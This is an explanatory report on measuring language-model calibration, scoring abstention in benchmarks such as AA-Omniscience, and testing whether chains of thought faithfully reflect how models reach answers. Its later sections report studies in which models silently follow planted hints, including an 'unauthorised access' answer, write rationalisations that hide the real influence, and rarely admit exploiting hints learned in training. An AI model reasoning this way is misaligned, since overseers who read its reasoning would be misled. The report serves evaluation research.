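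Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of small language models on a human-translated multiple-choice exam in 15 languages. They used the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence. With Meta's LLaMA3, Chinese had the worst ECE, 0.42, but the third-best Brier score, 0.196, behind English and Yoruba.

Low accuracy can produce a result like this, but it can't explain the Chinese figures. An ECE of 0.42 implies a calibration term of at least 0.42², or about 0.18. LLaMA3 got 23% of the Chinese questions right, which gives an uncertainty term of about 0.18 as well. Its AUROC was 0.51, so there was probably little resolution to subtract from the sum of these terms, and the Brier score should have been about 0.35. Either the researchers calculated it differently or one of the numbers is wrong. The Arabic figures have a similar problem.

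LLaMA3 had a better (lower) Brier score in Yoruba than in Portuguese, 0.194 against 0.218, even though its confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Yoruba, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.71. It answered 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly and 50% of the Portuguese ones, which made the Brier score's uncertainty term 0.05 lower for Yoruba. Portuguese has the higher skill score, 0.13 against 0.02.

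ECE and AUROC also differed on how much worse the models did outside English. For Qwen3, ECE was nearly the same in English (0.12) and in the other languages on average (0.14), but AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73. For Olmo3, ECE was slightly better outside English, while AUROC dropped from 0.65 to 0.56.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, using 347,496 chains of thought from six models on clinical, financial, legal, mathematical and other questions. It tests more than ten methods that predict from a representation of the reasoning whether the answer is right. Methods that encode the reasoning as text achieved the best AUROC, 0.672, while methods that account for its structure achieved the best ECE, 0.148. No method was best on both measures, and more complicated designs did not reliably beat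 simpler ones.

An AUROC of 0.672 means that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three, which is a weak basis for deciding what to check. The researchers suspect there is a limit to how well methods can perform if they use only the models' internal activations, averaged over chunks of reasoning. Their results don't show how well the newest models can judge their own answers.

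They call the pattern a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, but the trade-off isn't mathematically necessary. An evaluator can relabel confidences without changing their order, for example by turning every 0.9 into 0.7, which can improve ECE and leaves AUROC unchanged. In principle, then, the method with the best AUROC could also be made well calibrated, though it is hard to find a relabelling that still works on new kinds of questions. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because relabelling that preserves the order can't add a distinction that the original confidences lack.

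### Penalising wrong answers and allowing "I don't know"

AUROC and the Brier score both require a confidence estimate for every answer. An evaluator can work without these estimates by letting the model decline to answer and deducting points for wrong answers.

Ordinary grading gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess can raise a score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking scheme suggested that such a response might score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

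The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds.

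With a threshold of 0.5, Flat answers every question and averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. Sharp answers only the questions it gets right and averages 0.7. At a threshold of 0.75, Flat abstains from every question and scores 0, while Sharp still averages 0.7.

Exams such as the American SAT once penalized wrong answers. The paper's main addition is to state the threshold in the instructions. If the instructions omit the penalty, the right level of caution is unclear, and a cautious model will beat its rivals under one penalty and lose to them under another. If the instructions include it, a single model can be best at every threshold, and an evaluator can check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. The paper also recommends adding these penalties to the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easily outweighed by all the tests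 that reward guessing.

The paper accepts that the thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but that harm varies with the question and the user. The scheme also treats every mistake as equally bad.

Averaging a penalty test over many thresholds gives a score closely related to the Brier score. Suppose the evaluator multiplies all the points by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and averages the results over every threshold t from 0 to 1. A model that answers whenever its confidence c is above t then earns c − c²/2 for each right answer and loses c²/2 for each wrong one. Its average score per question is (accuracy − Brier score)/2. For models of equal accuracy, this average therefore gives the same ranking as the Brier score, whereas a test with one fixed penalty measures performance at only one threshold.

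### The AA-Omniscience Index

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a prominent benchmark with a fixed penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it as a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions, which models answer without search or other tools. The score runs from −100 to 100:

Index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions score zero. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. But the paper describes an instruction to answer only if confident and mentions no threshold. A model that interprets "confident" as 90% sure will withhold answers that would have raised its score on average.

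In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus came top with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have come fourth. Soon afterwards Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to its accuracy.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions, and renamed the index the "net score". It removed questions that had become too easy, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The company defines this rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses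 that were not fully correct, including abstentions.

The net score equals accuracy minus the share of all questions answered wrongly, so any two of the net score, accuracy and hallucination rate determine the third. The figures marked ≈ in the table are calculated this way. The version 1 percentages come from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*.

| Model | Version | Score | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
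|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 54 | ≈59% | ≈5% | ≈37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 46 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈10% | ≈69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | ≈44 | 51% | ≈7% | ≈42% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | ≈44 | 63% | ≈19% | ≈18% | 51% |

Argon and Astra have nearly the same score on version 1. Astra gives more right answers but also more than twice as many wrong ones, while Argon leaves far more questions without a full answer. A researcher who checks every claim might prefer Astra, while someone who can't check would be safer with Argon.

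The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. Carbon beats Fable 5.1 when the scoring deducts one point for each wrong answer. If the same answers were scored with a penalty below about 0.54, Fable 5.1 would be ahead. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, although a model told about the higher penalty might well abstain more often.

The hallucination rate is easy to confuse with the net score. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate because of its net score of 54, but Argon's hallucination rate on the current leaderboard is much lower. A model can also improve on one measure and get worse on the other. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on the benchmark over its predecessor, while its hallucination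 rate rose by 14 points to 50%. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%.

A model can even raise its hallucination rate by learning something. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, and gives a partial answer or none to the other 10. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it learned the answers to those 10 and changed nothing else, its rate would be 22/22, or 100%. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index doesn't use the net score, but gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Learning the 10 answers would therefore lower Fable 5.1's score on that index by about half a point, while raising its net score from 46 to 56.

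## How the faithfulness of stated reasoning is tested

Evaluators can't check faithfulness against an answer key, as they can with calibration. Researchers can record every number an open model computes, but nobody can yet turn those numbers into a list of reasons to compare with the chain of thought. Every test is therefore indirect. The evaluator usually changes the question, the written reasoning or the model itself, and draws conclusions from the effect on the answer.

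### What counts as faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for the definition of faithfulness, but it pointed out that nobody had defined what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes.

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful to the model's process. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. People can't assess faithfulness just by reading an explanation, because they would already need to understand the model's process to tell whether the explanation matched it.

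An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighted words played no part in how the system reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities. Correctness is also separate, as in the earlier example of the misread timetable.

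Any readable explanation leaves out most of the computation, so a critic can always find a case where the explanation and the computation differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is on particular tasks, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful. Most of the tests below produce a percentage, but they usually calculate it from a yes-or-no judgment of each chain of thought.

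Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests don't measure faithfulness. Most of them only compare one output with another, and a model could give matching outputs while using different internal processes to answer and to explain. On this view, passing a test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Passing may not even be necessary, because a faithful chain of thought can fail any of these tests. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, also found that common measures often did no better than chance at identifying the more faithful of two explanations.

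### Hint tests: from one question to a percentage

In a hint test, the evaluator plants a cue that points to a particular answer and checks whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In some of their prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was (A), and in others the user suggested an answer. The models often followed these cues but gave other reasons for their answers.

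Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical current procedure. Here it is applied to a multiple-choice version of the earlier train-journey question, with invented responses:

1. The evaluator asks how long the journey takes, without a hint. The model chooses (C), 145 minutes.
2. The evaluator picks a wrong option at random, in this case (B), 135 minutes. A sentence before the question now attributes that answer to a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject.
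3. The model answers again. It works through the times, miscounts the last part of the journey and chooses (B). The evaluator counts the hint as having influenced the model, because the answer changed and the new answer matches the hint.
4. Another model, acting as a judge, reads the chain of thought. The text never mentions the professor, so the judge marks it unfaithful.

Suppose the evaluator does this with 500 questions. The model keeps its original answer on 360, switches to the hinted answer on 120 and switches to some other answer on 20. The judge finds that the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 48 of the 120 switches to the hinted answer, so the faithfulness rate is 48/120, or 40%.

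The remaining 380 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them for the reasoning to report. The model silently followed the hint on 72 of the 500 questions, or 14%, a rate that the 40% doesn't show. A company that relies on reading chains of thought to catch bad influences needs both figures.

The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. The table uses Young's results for five models. The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the share of hinted questions on which the model followed the hint by the share of those cases in which it did not acknowledge the hint.

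| Model | Followed the hint | Acknowledged it when followed | Followed it silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20% | 73% | ≈5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 75% | ≈10% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22% | 40% | ≈14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45% | 68% | ≈14% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 56% | ≈16% |

Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the lowest faithfulness rate, but it silently follows hints about as often as Qwen3.5-27B because it follows fewer hints overall. MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same faithfulness rate, but DeepSeek-R1 silently follows hints about twice as often.

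Some answers switch to the hinted option by chance. Some would change on a second run even without a hint, and with four options, about a third of those changes will land on the hinted one. If 6% of answers would have changed anyway, about 2% of all questions will wrongly count as influenced, although the model had no influence to acknowledge. This hardly matters for a hint that really changes 40% of answers, but for a hint that changes only 4%, a third of the cases counted as influenced would be accidents.

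*CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. It also counts only cases where the model answered correctly without the hint and then switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. This makes it easier to attribute the change to the hint, but it leaves out hints that point to the right answer, which models may treat differently. Young cites a study by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

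### What hint tests have found

The best-known figures come from Yanda Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

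Young extended this work to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test used six types of hint and 498 questions from the same two exams. Besides the professor's opinion, the hints included a false claim that the model had previously chosen the answer, an answer key hidden in formatting tags, a note about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. The sixth type added no text but reordered the options so that the target answer always came first.

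The five types of text hint changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, classified 70% of these cases as acknowledging the hint, though a different classifier put the figure at 83%. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

The type of hint mattered almost as much as the model. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer 79% of the time and the grader's expected answer 78% of the time, but the professor's opinion only 54% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer 36% of the time. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, while deference to an expert is harder for them to acknowledge. Some answers may also have changed to match the hint by chance, which would lower the 36% figure. The hint about an earlier answer changed only about 11% of answers,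 and Young counts a change as influence even if it would have happened without the hint.

DeepSeek-R1 had a faithfulness rate of 75% in Young's study, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model between the studies. A faithfulness rate depends on how it is measured as well as on the model, and is hard to interpret without the wording of the hints.

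Young also searched separately for hint-related keywords in the chain of thought and in the final response. On average, about 88% of chains of thought contained these keywords, compared with 29% of final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a final response may leave out the hint because it is short. Either way, a user who sees only the final response will miss most of the acknowledgements.

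Agents often pick up cues from sources other than the user's message, such as emails and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political leaning or some other preference appeared either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool. The judge checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, rather than whether it mentioned the preference at all.

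All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, even though the cue's wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Each preference had only two sides, so some answers would have matched the user's side by chance rather than because of the cue. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue.

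### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any short text must omit some of what influenced the answer, but the steps it includes may still have mattered. Chains of thought that fail hint tests often pass other faithfulness tests.

To support this argument, they sampled many responses to each hinted question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. If *n* responses followed the hint and *c* of them mentioned it, the estimate is

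faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With the professor hint, Google's small Gemma 3 4B model reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. More samples made little difference when the hint was in formatting tags or visual markers.

The result shows that Gemma could mention the professor, but a user normally reads one response, not 16. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would have a 0.89 probability of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. An incomplete explanation is also seriously flawed when it omits what changed the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank raise the stronger objection that, with subtle cues, the model may be unable to detect the pattern that influences it, so it could hardly be expected to report it.

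### Damaging the reasoning

Hint tests can show that the reasoning left something out, but not whether the answer depended on what the reasoning contained. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by altering the chain of thought before the model gave its final answer.

| Change to the chain of thought | Warning sign | Possible explanation |
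|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after each sentence in turn | The answer stays the same | The model had already settled on its answer |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | The model ignores its written steps |
| Replace it with rows of dots | Accuracy improves over answering directly | The extra tokens allow useful computation that the text doesn't show |
| Paraphrase it | Accuracy falls | The exact wording carried hidden information |

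One of their questions stated that 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. The researchers then had another model change 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. The original model continued from there and calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, which shows that its answer depended on the written steps.

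The team ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model using eight multiple-choice exams, four of which are shown in the table. The last two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Exam | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% → 43% | 44% | 52% |
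| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% → 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 2% | 7% |

Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected it. These results were evidence against hidden computation and hidden codes in that model. But they are old, and current reasoning models have had much more training in using long chains of thought.

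The ARC Easy result is ambiguous. The model may have written the reasoning to accompany an answer it had already reached. But it got 96% of these questions right without any reasoning, so cutting the text could hardly have changed many answers. Similarly, a person who knows that 7 × 8 = 56 can honestly explain why, and covering half of the explanation won't change their answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is reached can still be faithful.

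The same ambiguity affects the study's best-known finding, that larger models were less faithful. On seven of the eight exams, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model may have been able to answer more questions without reasoning. In a follow-up with addition problems, reasoning made less difference when the problems were easier or the model was larger, which fits this explanation.

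Testing questions that the model can't answer without reasoning would remove much of the ambiguity. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 finding that models may keep writing long after they have reached an answer. In that case, only the early sentences might contribute to the answer, and a single verdict on the whole text would hide that.

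A changed answer can also make unfaithful reasoning look faithful. In the train example, the model adopted the professor's answer without saying so and wrote a calculation to match. If its final answer depended on that calculation, it would pass a truncation test despite failing the hint test. The inserted-mistake test can have the opposite problem, because a model that notices and corrects the mistake will keep its original answer and look as if it had ignored the text.

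### Changing the facts that the reasoning relies on

An explanation often implies what would have happened if the facts had been different. If a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason, an evaluator can raise the income, change nothing else and ask again. The evaluator can then restore the income and change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. If changing the neighbourhood alters the decision but raising the income doesn't, the explanation was probably unfaithful.

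*Walk the Talk?* (2025) automates edits of this kind. A language model receives a list of the concepts in a question, changes or removes one, keeps the others the same and checks that the new question still makes sense. Keeping the others the same is hard because a higher income, for example, may also suggest a different job or age.

An older version starts with the edit instead of the explanation. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) searches for words that change the model's answer when inserted into the question, then checks whether the new explanation mentions them. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) more simply adds a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. As in a hint test, an edit counts only if it changes the answer.

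Another test in the 2023 paper turns the explanation into a new question. If the stated reasons were enough to produce the original answer, the model should give the same answer to the new question. Creating these questions requires rules written for each dataset. Parcalabescu and Frank note that the share of explanations the test flagged as unfaithful reached 14% on one dataset and 40% on another.

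These tests work poorly when an answer has several sufficient causes. If the loan applicant also has too much debt, raising the income won't change the decision, even if low income was one of the model's reasons. An inserted word can also change the answer by shifting the model's attention to another part of the question, in which case the word isn't the real reason for the new answer.

### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

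Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the question contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The evaluator hides different combinations of input words and measures how much each word raises or lowers the probability of the output. Because an explanation contains many tokens, the method calculates each input word's contribution to every token and averages the results.

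After scaling the contributions so that their absolute values add up to 1, the evaluator calculates

CC-SHAP = Σ_j a_j e_j / ( √(Σ_j a_j²) · √(Σ_j e_j²) )

where a_j is word *j*'s contribution to the answer and e_j its contribution to the explanation. A score of 1 means that the two patterns match, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite.

In the train example, suppose the professor's opinion contributes 0.8 to the answer and the train times contribute 0.2, while the opinion contributes 0.1 to the explanation and the times contribute 0.9. The score is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) / (0.825 × 0.906), or about 0.35. The low score shows the mismatch, so no one has to judge whether the text acknowledges the hint.

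Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, all now old, on five tasks with 100 examples each. On the three tasks in their main results, average scores for chains of thought ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. Chat models generally scored higher than the base models they came from, and model size had no clear effect. The measure took about four minutes per example. It also requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

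A high score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model can use the same words in different ways to produce its answer and its explanation. Both might depend heavily on "14:50" and "17:15" even if the model guessed the answer and then wrote a calculation to match.

### Unlearning a step

After an evaluator deletes a sentence from a model's chain of thought, such as one stating that Paris is in France, the model can still recall the fact from its parameters. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself.

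In one test, researchers started with questions that a model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought, and split each chain into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a separate copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less likely, then asked the copy for an answer with no written reasoning. If unlearning any one sentence changed the answer, they counted the whole chain of thought as faithful.

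The researchers also had to show that they had not simply damaged the model. Its accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, and on average 95% to 99.5% of its answers to other questions from the same dataset did not change. When both the direct answer and the reasoned answer changed, the new reasoning usually supported a different answer than the old reasoning did.

Across four small models and four datasets, the unlearning method classified 22% to 71% of chains of thought as faithful. A test that inserted mistakes into the chains of thought gave 16% to 65% on the same questions, and the unlearning figure was higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The steps whose removal had the largest effect were often not the ones people considered important. The correlation between a step's effect and human ratings of how well it supported the answer was only 0.15.

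Tutek and colleagues call their rate a lower bound, because unlearning can fail to remove the knowledge, or the model may reach the same answer another way. But the rate can also be too high. If unlearning one sentence has a 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, and these accidents are independent, a five-sentence chain has a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of passing by accident. Some of the changed answers on other questions may have been legitimate, since those questions sometimes relied on the same facts.

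*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on the model's internal activations instead of retraining it. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They identify features active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning, remove these shared features and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. In five open models, removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing the same number of randomly chosen ones. Some of the concepts that affected the answer's probability never appeared in the written reasoning.

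This brings the evaluator closer to the process that the text is supposed to describe, but it also shows that a chain of thought can draw on the right concepts without mentioning them. Like the unlearning test, it covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, so it leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the answer. The written steps are most likely to have mattered in those cases.

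## Whether faithfulness tests agree and detect unfaithful reasoning

Studies that differed in several ways reported faithfulness rates of 39% and 75% for DeepSeek-R1. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) varied only the scoring.

### Three classifiers, one set of responses

Young took the 10,276 cases from the earlier hint tests in which one of twelve open-weight models had switched to the hinted answer, and classified each chain of thought in three ways. A search for 38 keyword patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of cases. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models voted on the cases the search had missed. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, judged that the hint had served as a reason for the answer in 69.7% of cases.

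The size of the gap depended heavily on the type of hint.

| Hint | Cases | Faithful: search plus panel | Faithful: Claude Sonnet 4 | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97% | 54% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 69% | 36% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Answer key in formatting tags | 1,531 | 60% | 70% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88% | 79% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
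| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 81% | 78% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

(Young's figures for the keyword search alone don't add up. The rates by model average about 74%, which matches the headline, but the rates by hint type average about 82%.)

Cohen's kappa measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall rate but assigned its verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the professor hint, the panel's rate was 0.972 and Sonnet's was 0.539, so they would agree by chance on 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537 of the cases. They agreed on 0.565, which gives a kappa of (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06.

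Given how often each classifier reported faithfulness, the highest possible kappa was only 0.064, so the low score doesn't mean their judgments were nearly unrelated. The panel marked 56 of the professor cases as unfaithful, and Sonnet agreed on 54 of them. Nearly all the disagreement came from 883 cases that the panel marked faithful and Sonnet marked unfaithful, so the cause was Sonnet's stricter standard rather than noise.

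The grader hint shows the opposite pattern. The two rates are within three points of each other, and Young concludes that the choice of classifier barely matters there. This is true of the average, but the choice does matter when judging a single response, because the classifiers disagreed on 543 cases, nearly one in five. The rates are close because the disagreements in each direction mostly cancelled out.

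Much of the difference in strictness comes from what counts as acknowledging a hint. In one pattern that Young describes, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it has also arrived at B. The keyword search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the hint. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the text doesn't present the answer as depending on the hint. Young considers both readings defensible, and they suit different purposes. A mention is enough for someone scanning responses for signs of outside influence, but the text would mislead someone trying to find out why the model chose B, because the model chose a different answer without the hint.

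The choice of classifier also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked 1st of the twelve under the panel, with 98.9%, and 7th under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from 9th to 3rd. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, but with only twelve models its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Young had no human labels and doesn't claim that any classifier is correct. Young recommends running at least two and publishing the range. Most research groups could probably afford this, since Sonnet's verdicts on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99.

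### Edited models as an answer key

Two classifiers could agree perfectly and both be wrong. To find out whether a test works, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know.

Zaman and Srivastava created some by editing models' knowledge. Take the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" In one edited copy of a model she is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both copies answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the researcher copy and unfaithful to the lawyer copy. A good faithfulness metric, applied to the researcher copy, should score that explanation above the one about lawyers. The metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does:

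D(F) = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[F(e_i, M_i) > F(u_i, M_i)]

F is the metric, M_i is the edited model, e_i is the explanation faithful to it, and u_i is the unfaithful one. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a metric that scored explanations at random would get about 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics. Four alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with dots or paraphrasing it. The other three are CC-SHAP; the test that inserts words into the question; and simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. The table gives diagnosticity for the chain-of-thought metrics, with Qwen2.5-7B before the slash and Gemma-2-9B after it.

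| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

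No metric scored significantly above chance (0.5) on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly above chance in five of its eight results, but it never scored above 0.61. No metric scored significantly above chance on the multi-step questions.

On fact-checking, the dots test did well with Qwen, but with Gemma it usually rated the unfaithful explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that damaged text can confuse a model and shift its probabilities for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

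The design's 0.5 baseline is misleading for metrics that give only yes-or-no verdicts, because the formula counts ties as failures. The inserted-word test scored 0.000 on every task, probably because it couldn't tell the two explanations apart, not because it always chose the wrong one. The researchers had prepared both explanations in advance, so neither could mention the inserted word and both would normally get the same verdict. With Qwen on fact-checking, the cutting test scored 0.03 when it gave yes-or-no verdicts and 0.75 when it used changes in probability. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic, but some of that advantage comes from having fewer ties.

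The labels are also reliable only if the edits worked. In the main experiments, the "edit" was a statement placed in the prompt. The researchers checked that it had worked by testing whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other one. It did for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.94 and 0.32 on analogies are therefore weak evidence of how well it works. Changing the model's parameters instead of its prompt gave lower scores overall, though the metrics ranked in a broadly similar order.

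The explanations were mostly short synthetic texts that spelled out the edited fact, which should make the task easier than spotting a rationalisation in a long chain of thought. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, diagnosticity was generally lower still. Both main models are small and old. A follow-up with models of up to 72 billion parameters found no consistent trend, but it covered only four of the metrics. The study is a good reason not to assume that these metrics work, but it is weak evidence of how well they would work on current reasoning models.

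### Expert labels

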